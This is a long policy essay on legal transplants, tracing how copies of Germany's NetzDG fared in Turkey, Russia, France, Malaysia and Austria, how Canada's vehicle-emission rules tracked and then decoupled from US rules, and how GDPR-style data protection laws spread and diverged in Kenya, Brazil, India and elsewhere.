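Germany repealed NetzDG for reasons other than the law's failure. Holznagel reports in *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* that platforms took down on average about 10 to 20% of the content users complained about and made most decisions within 24 hours. By 2023 the authorities had fined Facebook for making its complaint form too hard to find, but no platform for systematically failing to remove content. Holznagel thinks the fear that platforms would delete too much lawful speech is unfounded.

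The published statistics do not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, so they cannot settle whether NetzDG led platforms to delete lawful speech. Platforms also delete far more under their own rules. Facebook removed 2,308 items under NetzDG in the first half of 2020, but more than 20 million worldwide under its own hate-speech policy in the second quarter alone. Mchangama and Alkiviadou, of the think tank Justitia, infer that NetzDG and its copies affected platforms mainly by pushing them to enforce their own rules more strictly. Holznagel, who helped draft the law at the justice ministry and disagrees with Justitia about much else, also thinks the public debate may have had more effect than the law itself.

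The law's main difficulty was with the EU. In 2021 Germany began requiring platforms to report suspected serious crimes to the police and to let users appeal platform decisions internally. Google, Meta and others challenged the changes in court and largely won, at least in preliminary rulings. Under an EU directive from 2000, the member state where an online service is established is mainly responsible for regulating it, and for most of these companies that is Ireland.

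The EU then made its own rules in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Holznagel says that Germany's two additions of 2021 served as models for its Articles 18 and 20. A German act published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) repealed NetzDG's rules on complaints, deadlines and reports, leaving little more than a duty to name someone in Germany who can receive legal documents. On the day the act took effect, 14 May 2024, the federal network regulator became Germany's coordinator for enforcing the EU rules (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024).

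Germany had not deregulated, because the EU law is stronger overall than NetzDG. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) points out that the EU law covers all digital intermediary services, while NetzDG's main duties covered only large social networks. The EU law also requires platforms to explain their decisions and hear appeals, and its maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for the largest platforms is far more than NetzDG's €50 million. However, it has no general 24-hour deadline and instead asks platforms to decide on complaints in a timely, diligent and objective way. The EU thus dropped the short fixed deadline, which was among the features that foreign governments had borrowed most often.

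### Turkey

Turkey's parliament amended its internet law in July 2020, and a government spokesperson said "we looked at Germany as our starting point". Platforms with more than a million daily users in Turkey had to appoint a local representative, store users' data in the country and answer complaints within 48 hours. If they refused to appoint a representative, the authorities could slow their service until it was almost unusable.

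The most heavily used powers were older than NetzDG. Article 9 of Turkey's internet law let a single judge block online content for violating someone's personal rights, and the 2020 amendments let the judge order its removal as well. İFÖD, the Freedom of Expression Association in Istanbul, has identified 49,533 news items that judges acted against under Article 9 between 2014 and 2024. Germany's example helped the government justify adding to a system it already had.

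Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the 2020 changes to Article 9 in a ruling made public in January 2024, according to its *Constitutionality Review* (2024). It found that judges decided cases under the article without hearing both sides and gave only general reasons, and that the law contained no safeguards against arbitrary use. It also annulled a state agency's power to order the final removal of content as criminal even though no criminal court had ruled on it.

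The annulment of Article 9 took effect on 10 October 2024, but blocking continued by other routes. According to İFÖD's *An Alternative Censorship Channel After the Annulment of Article 9*, people who had relied on the article turned to other procedures, including injunctions from civil courts. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (2026) reports that politicians and businesses close to the government began to use Article 8/A, which concerns national security and public order, against news about alleged corruption. İFÖD counted just over 1.5 million blocked websites and domain names by the end of 2025, but that total covers every ground for blocking, including illegal gambling, so it does not measure political censorship. In March 2025, after police detained Istanbul's mayor, the authorities also slowed social media in the city for 42 hours, which İFÖD lists under a separate telecommunications law.

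Two years after Germany abandoned the 24-hour rule, Turkey shortened its deadline for carrying out removal orders. A law of May 2026 gives platforms with more than ten million daily visits one hour to carry out an order under Article 8/A, down from four hours, according to Yavuzdoğan Okumuş (2026), in *Recent Amendments To The Internet Law Numbered 5651 Concerning Social Media*. Parliament set 1 November 2026 as the starting date. CMS's *Türkiye's amends Internet Law with new framework for digital game platforms* explains that the 48-hour duty now covers every kind of complaint under the law, and that fines can reach 3% of global turnover. Parliament also rewrote the clause on removal and blocking that the Constitutional Court had annulled, according to Report's *Türkiye bans social media use for under-15s* (2026).

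Yavuzdoğan Okumuş, a lawyer in Istanbul, thinks the Turkish law somewhat resembles the EU's Digital Services Act but focuses more on supervision and enforcement. Turkey may therefore have replaced one European model with another, though neither model has a one-hour limit for orders of this kind.

### Russia

Members of the ruling United Russia party submitted a bill on 12 July 2017 that would have required social networks to remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. Its explanatory note cited NetzDG, and Reporters Without Borders called it a "copy-and-paste". In March 2019 President Putin signed two laws that punished "unreliable information" and "blatant disrespect" for the state online. Mchangama and Fiss treat the bill and these laws as one entry, but under the 2019 laws a state agency, rather than a user, told websites what to remove, and it could order internet providers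 to block a site that refused.

A further Russian law, in force since February 2021, came closer to the German design by requiring a complaint form and regular public reports. But it also made large networks search for banned material themselves, including calls to join unauthorised protests. In December 2021 a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles, then about $98 million, for repeatedly failing to delete banned content. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and made "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Since September 2025 it has also fined people who deliberately search for material on the state's list of extremist content.

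Russia's rules have grown steadily harsher since 2017, and Germany's repeal of its law in 2024 made no visible difference to them. The German precedent helped the Russian government answer critics of its early bills, but the government now blocks whole platforms and has little further need of a model for complaint procedures.

### France, Malaysia and Austria

Three other countries gave up their versions, two of them years before Germany did. France's bill, known as the Avia law after the deputy who sponsored it, cited NetzDG in its preface and gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously hateful content once a user reported it. In June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down most of the law before those duties could take effect. It objected that platforms would decide what was illegal without a judge, and that a short deadline backed by heavy penalties would lead them to remove anything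 a user reported.

Some of these objections also applied to NetzDG, which left the first decision to platforms. But the German law allowed more time for difficult cases and normally required a court ruling before a platform could be fined over particular posts. The French law had dropped both protections. Lewis (2023) attributes the different outcomes partly to constitutional theory, arguing that France protects speech more broadly than Germany.

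Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018. Within weeks a court convicted a man who had claimed in a video that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. Police said they took eight. A new government came to power the following month and promised to repeal the act. The opposition-led senate blocked its first attempt, but the second succeeded in December 2019. In 2021 a later government brought back similar offences through a temporary emergency ordinance limited to the pandemic and the state of emergency.

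Austria's close copy of NetzDG lapsed in February 2024. Austria, like Germany, is an EU member, so its law had to give way to the Digital Services Act. Austria is the only country described here whose law ended for the same reason as Germany's.

### Keeping the rule without the protection

Turkey and Russia both kept and extended their rules. They could do so because neither relied on German guidance, technical standards or court rulings. They had borrowed a deadline, some procedures and a justification, and a government needs the justification mainly while it is passing a bill.

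NetzDG worked as it did partly because of Germany's courts, whose independence other countries could not copy by statute. The courts had long interpreted the offences the law listed, and they were willing to rule against the government, as they did in cases brought by Google and Meta. Turkey's Constitutional Court was willing too, but İFÖD reports that in many cases lower judges refused to reopen decisions that the court had found to violate free expression. Parliament then passed a replacement.

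These laws also survived for a different reason from the colonial codes, which mostly stayed in force because nobody took up their repeal. Officials in Ankara and Moscow use their powers constantly and keep adding to them. They want to control speech, whereas Germany's stated purpose was to protect people from hate and threats. Counting only the laws still in force would make it look as if protection had outlasted its origin in Turkey and Russia. Judging whether a surviving rule still protects anyone requires knowing who can give orders under it and whether a court can stop them.

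## Canada's vehicle-emission rules, written to track the United States

Turkey and Russia could extend their copies of NetzDG because nothing in them depended on Germany. Canada's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars and light trucks depend on the United States, because parts of the Canadian regulations consist only of references to American ones. Canada's limits therefore weakened when the US weakened its own in 2020, without any decision by the Canadian government. They stayed in force when the US repealed its limits in 2026, because the Canadian government had reworded the reference in the meantime.

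Canada has a strong commercial reason to copy American vehicle-emission rules. Its factories send more than 90% of the vehicles they make to the United States, and about half of the vehicles it imports come from there. It has also followed American rules for decades. According to *Canada*, an online guide to the country's vehicle rules, in 1982 Parliament passed binding fuel standards parallel to the American ones, but the government left them dormant until 2007 because carmakers had agreed to meet them voluntarily.

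### Fixed and moving references

Incorporation by reference means that a law adopts another text by citing it. A fixed reference adopts the text as it stood on a set date, as the American reception statutes did, while a moving reference also adopts every later amendment. Alternatively, a drafter can copy the foreign text in full, which works like a fixed reference.

Canada used all of these methods in one set of regulations. The *Passenger Automobile and Light Truck Greenhouse Gas Emission Regulations* (2010) define "CFR" as the US Code of Federal Regulations "as amended from time to time", so references to the Code include later US amendments unless another provision specifies a fixed version.

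| Part of the Canadian regulations | Link to the US text |
|---|---|
| Limits for model years 2012–2016 | Numbers written out in the Canadian text |
| Limits for model year 2017 onwards | Moving reference until December 2023, then fixed at 28 February 2022 |
| Methods for calculating a fleet's emissions | Mostly moving references |
| Extra credit for electric and other advanced vehicles | Formula copied out |

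The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) corrected an error in the copied formula in April 2020. According to *Orders in Council* (2021), published in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, the correction did not apply in Canada because Canadian drafters had reproduced the formula. A reference to the US rule as amended would have included the correction automatically. Instead, the environment minister had to issue temporary orders in 2020 and 2021 so that companies could claim the intended credits.

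### The 2020 rollback

In 2012 the EPA set limits that tightened every year until model year 2025. In April 2020, under President Trump, it published weaker limits for model years 2021 to 2026, which took effect that June. California and other states sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington put the case on hold in 2021, after the Biden administration began rewriting the rule. The EPA's replacement took effect on 28 February 2022 and restored tighter limits from model year 2023, but left the weaker limits for 2021 and 2022 in place.

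Each vehicle's limit depends on its model year and its footprint, the area between its four wheels. Before the rollback, the Code set the 2022 limit for cars between 41 and 56 square feet at 3.69 × footprint − 1.1 grams of carbon dioxide per mile (EPA 2013). The rollback changed it to 3.88 × footprint − 0.1. This raised the limit for a car of 46 square feet, about the size of a Honda Civic, from 168.6 to 178.4 grams, or by about 6%. The limit for a light truck of 60 square feet rose from 263.2 to 287.0 grams, or by 9%, and most new vehicles sold in Canada are light trucks.

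A company compares its fleet's average emissions with the average of its vehicles' limits, weighted by sales, so individual vehicles can exceed their own limits. Suppose an importer sold 30,000 of these cars in Canada in model year 2022 and 10,000 smaller ones of 41 square feet, whose limit had risen from 150 to 159 grams. Its fleet limit would have risen from 164 to 174 grams. If its fleet averaged 170 grams, the importer would have had a deficit to offset with credits under the old rule but would have earned credits under the new one.

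The rise in the US limits applied in Canada because Canada's regulations still adopted those limits as they changed. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Passenger Automobile and Light Truck Greenhouse Gas Emission Regulations* (2026), a proposal to write the limits into Canadian law, gives the weaker American figures for model years 2021 and 2022. The tighter American limits for 2023 applied in Canada for the same reason.

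Canada followed the US more deliberately on truck trailers. In 2018 it adopted greenhouse gas standards for trailers built from 2020 onwards, matching an American rule. A legal challenge kept the American standards from applying, and the EPA repealed them in 2024. Canada's standards remained in law, so successive ministers suspended them with eight temporary orders, the first in May 2019 and the latest in November 2025. Canada Gazette's *Orders in Council* (2025) explains that Canadian trailer makers and trucking firms are mostly small and would have been at a disadvantage if they alone had to comply. The government accepted that the suspension would save the industry less money than the standards would have saved in fuel.

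### California as a substitute

In June 2019, while the Trump administration was preparing the rollback, Canada and California signed a memorandum of understanding to cooperate on cleaner vehicles and fuels. It did not oblige either side to adopt the other's limits. IGARR's *Canada* (2023) recounts that in December 2020 the Canadian government went further and said it intended to align its rules after 2025 with the most stringent in North America, which would have let it choose between US federal and California standards.

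Canada's regulations exclude standards set by any American authority other than the EPA, so Ottawa would have had to rewrite them before it could cite a Californian limit. California's standards are also a weak safeguard against a federal retreat, because the state needs a federal waiver to set them. The first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse gas and electric vehicle rules in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress cancelling the waiver for the state's newest car rules, and California is contesting the cancellation in court.

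California's influence is easier to see in the zero-emission sales requirement that Canada adopted in December 2023. California had used such requirements for decades. Canada's version required 20% of new vehicles offered for sale to be electric, plug-in hybrid or fuel cell in model year 2026, rising to 60% in 2030 and 100% in 2035. Canada wrote these percentages into its own regulations, so the U.S. government's action against California had no legal effect on them.

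The same amendments replaced the moving reference to the American emission limits with a fixed one, to the limits as they stood on 28 February 2022, the day the tighter American limits took effect. After that, neither a rollback nor a tightening in the United States would automatically change Canada's limits. When the EPA adopted stricter limits in April 2024 for model years 2027 to 2032, Canada's stayed at the 2026 level.

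### The repeal of 2026

The EPA's authority to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles rested on its 2009 endangerment finding that these gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency proposed withdrawing the finding in July 2025 and did so on 12 February 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states that without the finding, the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to set such limits, so the agency repealed all of them for cars, trucks and their engines. The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. AMTA's *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Endangerment Finding*, written for Alberta's trucking industry, reports that states and local governments have sued, and that such challenges go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In August 2026 the Canadian government was still treating the repeal as final.

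The American limit for a 46-square-foot car of model year 2026 was 130.0 grams per mile until the repeal removed it. The Canadian limit is still 130.0 grams, and it applies to later model years until Canada changes it. A company selling the same car in both countries now has to meet a greenhouse gas limit only in Canada, the smaller market.

Many of the references to American methods for checking compliance, however, still changed with the American rules. According to an EPA (2026) fact sheet, manufacturers no longer have to measure, control or report these emissions, even for earlier model years. Canadian law still required the calculations but pointed to American provisions that the EPA had repealed.

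An earlier change to the US rules had already disrupted Canada's. In April 2024, an EPA rule moved the section on calculating emissions from plug-in hybrids, so the Canadian regulations cited a section that no longer existed. More than half of the companies they covered needed that calculation. The minister fixed the citation with temporary orders in January and November 2025. The power to issue these orders is meant to let a minister quickly realign Canada with a foreign rule that has changed. Each order lasts a year at most, so the power is poorly suited to a lasting break with the United States.

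In August 2026 the government proposed a permanent fix. References to the US Code would mean the Code as it stood on 18 June 2024, unless the regulations provide otherwise, and the limits for 2012 onwards would be written into the Canadian text. The regulations had still not changed on 19 October, six months after the American repeal took effect. Canada had kept its limits, but it has relied on the EPA to certify new vehicles, and the proposal does not replace that certification. The government says it will need a further amendment to redesign its compliance system without the American programme.

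### What Canada did with its independence

On 5 February 2026, a week before the EPA acted, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Canada would set its own emission standards. The government called them "sovereign", meaning not aligned with the EPA's, according to DieselNet's *Canada to repeal electric vehicle mandates*. The government would repeal the zero-emission sales requirement and replace it with stronger emission limits for model years 2027 to 2032. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported a target of 74 grams per mile, down from a fleet average of 172.

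Industry and environmental groups had disagreed about the sales requirement during a 60-day review in late 2025. Most manufacturers preferred emission limits that let them choose the technology, and their associations called the sales targets unattainable. Companies that import only electric vehicles wanted to keep the requirement and not delay it further. Some environmental and other non-governmental groups opposed any change, while others accepted lower annual targets. After the February announcement, manufacturers pressed for immediate repeal, while the non-governmental groups asked for strong emission limits to make up for the loss of the requirement.

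Western Standard, a Canadian news site, cites a September 2025 briefing note in which Canada's environment department said the American repeal would set the auto sector back "at least 15 years."

The government formally proposed to end the sales requirement in August 2026, when the new limits meant to replace it were not close to final, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds move to repeal EV sales mandate* (2026). On 21 October, Carney and Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, announced that Canada would hold its limits at the 2026 level through to 2029. The freeze was part of a plan for C$8.7 billion in investments, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Prime Minister Carney and Premier Ford launch new action plan* (2026). Carney said it would give carmakers breathing room from American tariffs. *Ottawa's tailpipe emissions delay a 'wait and see' approach to U.S. policy*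 (Murray, 2026) reported that experts thought the freeze would allow time to see where American policy went, while critics called it another environmental rollback.

In its own analysis, the government estimates that dropping the sales requirement will add 326 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and cause a net loss to society of C$90.3 billion. In an illustrative scenario, the promised limits would avoid about 145 million of those tonnes, but the scenario assumed that they would start tightening in 2028, which the freeze now rules out. In the same analysis, the government considered dropping the sales requirement while holding the limits at the 2026 level, which is now the policy until 2029, and warned that this would slow progress on emissions.

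Canada kept its emission limits after the United States repealed all of its own. It ended its sales requirement, which had no counterpart in US federal law. The government's reasons included tariffs, the end of purchase subsidies and a fall in electric vehicles' share of sales from 14% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. British Columbia and Quebec also moved to lower their own targets for 2035. American trade policy put pressure on all three governments and probably influenced these decisions more than the repeal did. But Canada does seem to have partly followed the United States with the October freeze, because it gave up, at least for now, the stricter course it had announced in February.

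### Choosing what should move

Drafters who copy a foreign rule have to decide separately how to copy its limits and its methods. A reference that updates with the foreign rule suits test procedures and definitions as long as the foreign agency still wants the rule to work, because everyone who uses the rule gets the agency's corrections. Using the same kind of reference for the limits lets a foreign government make a political decision for the country. A legislature that wants to keep its level of protection should write the limits into its own law or refer to the foreign rule as of a fixed date, and it must then tighten the limits itself.

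A one-way clause could combine the two by adopting foreign amendments automatically unless they raise or repeal a limit, in which case the previous text would continue to apply. This would be easy to administer for a limit in grams per mile but much harder for a duty such as "appropriate human oversight", because lawyers could argue for years over whether an amendment had weakened it.

Countries that copy a rule also need their own way to test compliance if the original country retreats. Canada's fixed limits survived the American repeal, but its regulators still have to replace the American certification they relied on. Countries whose AI laws rely on European technical standards could face a similar task.

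## How GDPR-style laws spread across Africa, Latin America and Asia

The countries that copied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly wrote the rules into their own statutes, which EU amendments cannot change directly. Canada, by contrast, tied parts of its emission rules to American law. The countries copied European data protection rules at different times over several decades, and many modified them. By November 2025, when the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR, few of their laws matched it closely.

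### What the GDPR contains

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs one of six lawful grounds to use such data. The person may consent, or the organisation may need the data to carry out a contract, obey a legal duty, protect someone's life or perform a public task. The sixth ground, "legitimate interests", covers an organisation's own purposes, such as preventing fraud, unless the person's interests outweigh them. Consent must be specific, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give.

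People can ask to see their data and have it corrected or erased. In some cases they can also take a copy to a competitor, a right called portability. An independent authority in each member state handles complaints and can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An organisation normally needs safeguards, such as Commission-approved contract clauses, to send personal data to a country without an adequacy decision. The regulation also binds organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

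Much of the content of GDPR-style laws is older than the GDPR. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more members than the EU, opened a data protection treaty called Convention 108 for signature in 1981. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 then required lawful grounds for processing data, supervisory authorities and limits on transfers. According to *Follow the Leader?*, Carrillo and Jackson's 2022 study of Latin America, the GDPR added explicit rights to erasure and portability, a duty to report data breaches, and direct obligations for "processors", the contractors that handle data for someone else.

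Many countries had copied the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive before the GDPR existed. Argentina did so in 2000 and Uruguay in 2008. The drafters of South Africa's law also worked from the directive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the GDPR as their template, but South Africa's parliament passed the law in November 2013, more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR.

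### Counting the copies

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has counted countries with data privacy laws since 2011, when he found 76. The total was 128 in November 2018 and 172 by 15 March 2025, according to his latest count, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*. Since 2020, an average of 5.4 countries a year have adopted their first data privacy law, compared with 3.3 a year since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973.

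Other counts are lower. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a membership body, counted 144 countries with comprehensive laws in January 2025, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Greenleaf's list is broader. In 2018 it included 18 places that were not independent states and ten countries whose laws covered only part of the economy or the public sector.

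A country can have a data privacy law without following the EU model. *Convention 108 and Convention 108+* (Greenleaf, 2018) counted a law as a data privacy law if it contained the basic elements shared since the early 1980s by Convention 108 and the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. To measure European influence, Greenleaf listed ten further principles that first appeared together in the EU's 1995 directive, including an independent authority, limits on sending data abroad and extra protection for sensitive data. The 75 laws outside Europe contained at least seven of the ten on average. Laws in the 20 largest economies outside Europe that had one averaged six.

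He then checked more than 30 countries outside Europe for newer features. Twenty let the data protection authority issue binding decisions and penalties, and 15 required organisations to report data breaches to it. Eleven had stricter rules on consent. Only four required impact assessments for risky uses of data, and three required organisations to show that they complied.

Greenleaf's estimate of the GDPR's reach is looser. Swift (2023), in *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*, quotes him as counting up to 67 countries outside Europe with significant GDPR influence, when his total was 162. The 67 include countries that adopted ideas such as portability shortly before the GDPR took effect. Greenleaf added that what they copied "varies a great deal", so the figure covers countries whose laws borrow noticeably from the GDPR without necessarily being equivalent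 to it.

Lawyers in these countries often think in European terms. Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 70 data protection experts, mostly from G20 economies, for *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance*. When asked about personal data, 20 described the concept as the same as in the GDPR, including nine of the 21 from Asia and Oceania and four of the ten from Africa. The researchers based their interview codes on the GDPR, which may have made similarities easier to find than differences.

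### Three countries and what they changed

Kenya, Brazil and India all started from European models when they wrote their data protection laws, but they changed the provisions that most affect how carefully companies comply.

| | EU's GDPR | Kenya's Act of 2019 | Brazil's law of 2018 | India's Act of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful grounds | Six | Close to the GDPR's, plus research | Ten, including protecting credit | Consent or a list of permitted uses |
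| Portability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfers abroad | Adequacy decision or safeguards | Safeguards; the government can require some processing to take place in Kenya | Adequacy decision or safeguards | Allowed unless the government restricts the destination |
| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover or 5 million shillings, whichever is lower | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to R$50 million per offence | ₹2.5 billion, whatever the turnover |

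#### Kenya

Kenya's 2010 constitution protects privacy, including against unnecessary demands for information about a person's private affairs. In 2019 the government began collecting fingerprints and photographs for a national digital identity scheme, and civil society groups sued. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act that November while the case was pending. Two months later the High Court ruled that the scheme could go ahead only under a proper regulatory framework. The government also hoped the Act would attract foreign technology companies. The EU supported the bill and later presented the Act as a model.

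Kenya's drafters kept most of the GDPR's structure but replaced "whichever is higher" with "whichever is lower" in the clause on fines. As a result, a multinational company and a large local school face the same ceiling of 5 million shillings, or about $39,000. The drafters also let a minister require that certain data be processed on servers in Kenya, a power the GDPR does not include.

Kenya's first data commissioner took office in November 2020. Her office estimated a resource gap of 76% in its strategic plan for 2022 to 2025. The office has mostly dealt with local cases. In September 2023 it fined a school 4.55 million shillings for publishing pupils' photographs without their parents' consent, and it also fined a nightclub and an online lender. Kenyan courts have handled larger cases. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises in exchange for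 cryptocurrency, to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. The judge objected to the inducement and to the lack of an adequate impact assessment, which is a requirement of European origin.

#### Brazil

Brazil's 1988 constitution already let people go to court to see and correct official records about themselves. Officials and academics had worked on a general data protection law for most of the 2010s before Congress approved it in July 2018. Rafael Zanatta, director of the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, told Swift that two events that spring created the opening, the GDPR taking effect and newspapers revealing that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He said Brazil's World Cup loss to Belgium in July also helped, because a national holiday would have displaced the vote if Brazil had won the tournament.

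Brazil's law has ten lawful grounds, including one for protecting credit, which suits lenders. It leaves much of the detail to the regulator, as is usual in the region. Carrillo and Jackson found that 12 of the 20 Latin American countries they studied had at least debated new data protection legislation since 2016. Countries that adopted GDPR provisions tended to do so in general terms, often with important omissions. Negri-Ribalta and her co-authors cite a review of 65 studies on compliance in Brazil, which concluded that software methods designed for the GDPR could not simply be adapted to the Brazilian law.

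Brazil's president, Michel Temer, vetoed the clauses that would have created a data protection regulator, then set one up by decree in December 2018 inside his own office. It gained formal autonomy in 2022. In September 2025 a presidential measure turned it into a regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts. Its first fine, in 2023, was R$14,400 (about $3,000) against a small company. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) note in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* that most of its early cases involved public bodies, and that its sanctions have concerned matters such as data breaches more than online tracking.

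Brazil's regulator has followed Europe's lead in acting against a large company at least once. It suspended Meta's plan to train AI on Brazilian users' data after the Irish regulator had objected to a similar plan (*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, 2024). It lifted the suspension in August 2024, after Meta agreed to give clearer notice and an easier way to opt out.

#### India

India's Supreme Court ruled in August 2017 that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. A government committee under a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, published a draft bill the following July. Freshfields' *The GDPR gets some stamps in its passport* called the draft the most direct and easily traceable example of the GDPR's influence. The version the government put to parliament in 2019 provided for an independent regulator, a right to data portability and fines of up to 4% of worldwide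 turnover. It also required companies to keep copies of sensitive data in India, a provision that large technology companies fought.

An Indian parliamentary committee spent two years on the country's data protection bill and proposed 81 amendments. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, saying it would write a new one, and parliament passed a much shorter act a year later. The 2023 Act drops the bill's right to data portability and its separate category for sensitive data. The government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, which decides cases but cannot make rules. The government can also exempt its own agencies from the Act.

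The Act is stricter than the GDPR on one point. Kamath and Teevan stress in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* that it has no general ground of legitimate interests, so a company building an AI training set normally has to ask for consent to each purpose. Their claim that the Act allows no processing without consent is overstated, because it lists permitted uses such as medical emergencies and state benefits. The Act also introduces "consent managers", registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place.

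India's data protection regulator has no track record yet. BSA (2026), a software industry association, expects the main duties in the country's data protection Act to take effect by May 2027, under rules issued in November 2025. The government has provided for a four-member board. By one estimate, the Act covers about 600 million entities.

India's withdrawal came more than three years before the Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR, so it did not follow an EU retreat. India had studied the European model closely and decided against much of it. Thailand's 2019 act, by contrast, took portability and breach notification from the GDPR, according to *The European model* by CNIL, France's data protection authority.

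### Costs and benefits

There is little evidence on what these laws cost in the countries that copied them, and the best-known figures come from Europe. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) cites a study in which the GDPR led EU firms to cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% compared with American firms. In another study it cites, the profits of European firms fell by 8.1% on average, and small firms bore most of the burden. Firms in Nairobi or São Paulo may be less able to absorb such costs, but they face lower fines and fewer inspections.

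Bhatti's figures for countries that copied the GDPR do not measure the effect of their data protection laws. One study found that increasing restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and raised prices by 1.9% between 2013 and 2018. South Africa passed its data protection act in 2013, but the main provisions took effect only in July 2020 (*A Survey on Data Markets*, 2024). Indonesia, also in that study, passed its GDPR-style law in 2022. For Kenya, Bhatti reports more than $1 billion of venture capital between 2012 and 2018 but gives no comparable figure for the years after its data protection act.

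Brazil's market for privacy-enhancing technologies had reached $3 billion by 2021. That year, the number of Western firms in it rose from none to 17, compared with four domestic ones. European-style rules seem to have created business for foreign suppliers that already knew the rules.

Bhatti cites a finding that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that obtained an EU adequacy decision, but most countries that copied the GDPR do not have one. The privacy benefit is easier to observe. Yu and his co-authors visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to advertising, analytics and social media trackers. They recorded an average of 4.8 per site from Germany and Spain and 9.7 from the eight countries outside the EU.

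Several of those eight, including Brazil and South Korea, also require consent before tracking. In South Korea, 75.9% of popular local sites connected to at least one tracker, but only 1.8% showed a cookie banner. The software never clicked on a banner. A connection doesn't prove a violation, but people in these countries clearly got less protection from a similar rule. Global companies voluntarily made up a little of the difference, with 28% of the international sites showing a banner in all ten countries.

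### Imperialism or local choice

Bhatti calls the spread of these laws "regulatory imperialism", arguing that the EU uses access to its market to make poorer countries adopt rules they had no part in writing. She wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which published her report and is partly funded by technology companies. The Commission alone decides which countries' data protection is adequate, and it had approved only two in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay, before adding Brazil in 2026, the year her report appeared.

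She wants governments in the Global South not to adopt the EU's data and AI rules wholesale, but to write flexible ones that favour innovation and to cooperate regionally. She faults Kenya, for example, for preferring the GDPR to the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. But that convention came into force only in 2023, four years after Kenya's Act, and its data protection rules also draw on European law.

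Her two main claims are also hard to reconcile. If the EU almost never grants adequacy decisions to poorer countries, the hope of getting one can explain only part of why dozens of them copied its law. Some may have copied it in that hope, and Kenya is still seeking a decision. But India dropped its GDPR-like bill without any visible penalty from the EU, and Kenya set lower fines than the GDPR does, which a government simply obeying the EU would be unlikely to do.

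Other scholars give local choice more weight. Schwartz (2019) found that the EU negotiated with individual countries, accepted different routes to adequacy and itself borrowed privacy ideas from abroad. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes most of the legislation abroad to the appeal of the European blueprint, which had attracted governments since 1981. Constitutional developments also support this view. Brazil's Supreme Court recognised data protection as a fundamental right in 2020, when it stopped telephone companies from handing customer records to the national statistics office, and Congress wrote the right into the constitution in 2022. Courts in India and Kenya were also pressing their governments while the laws were being written.

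I think local choice better explains why these countries decided to have data protection laws, and European influence better explains the wording. Lawyers who had to satisfy a constitutional court needed a text quickly, and Europe had the most complete one. The objection that European rules fit some countries poorly is still fair, and people who do not share ITIF's politics also raise it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) summarises concerns that the rules suit neither the social norms nor the enforcement capacity of many countries that adopt them.

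Greenleaf, by contrast, argued in a 2012 article quoted by barnoldlaw (2012) that adoption abroad gave Europe another reason to keep its standards. His argument concerns Europe's obligations to the countries that copied it, but the EU has no legal duty to consider them when it amends its own law.

### How far the copies had already drifted

Many countries were still applying older European ideas when the Commission made its proposal. Argentina's 2000 law was still in force. South Africa's act, which follows the directive, has no right to portability and caps fines at 10 million rand. Siems described the same pattern in company law.

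In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new laws. Botswana, Chile, Malaysia and Peru amended or replaced their rules in 2024, and many of the changes brought them closer to the GDPR. Chile debated its bill for years, and its government will now apply a law written to resemble a regulation that the EU may soon change.

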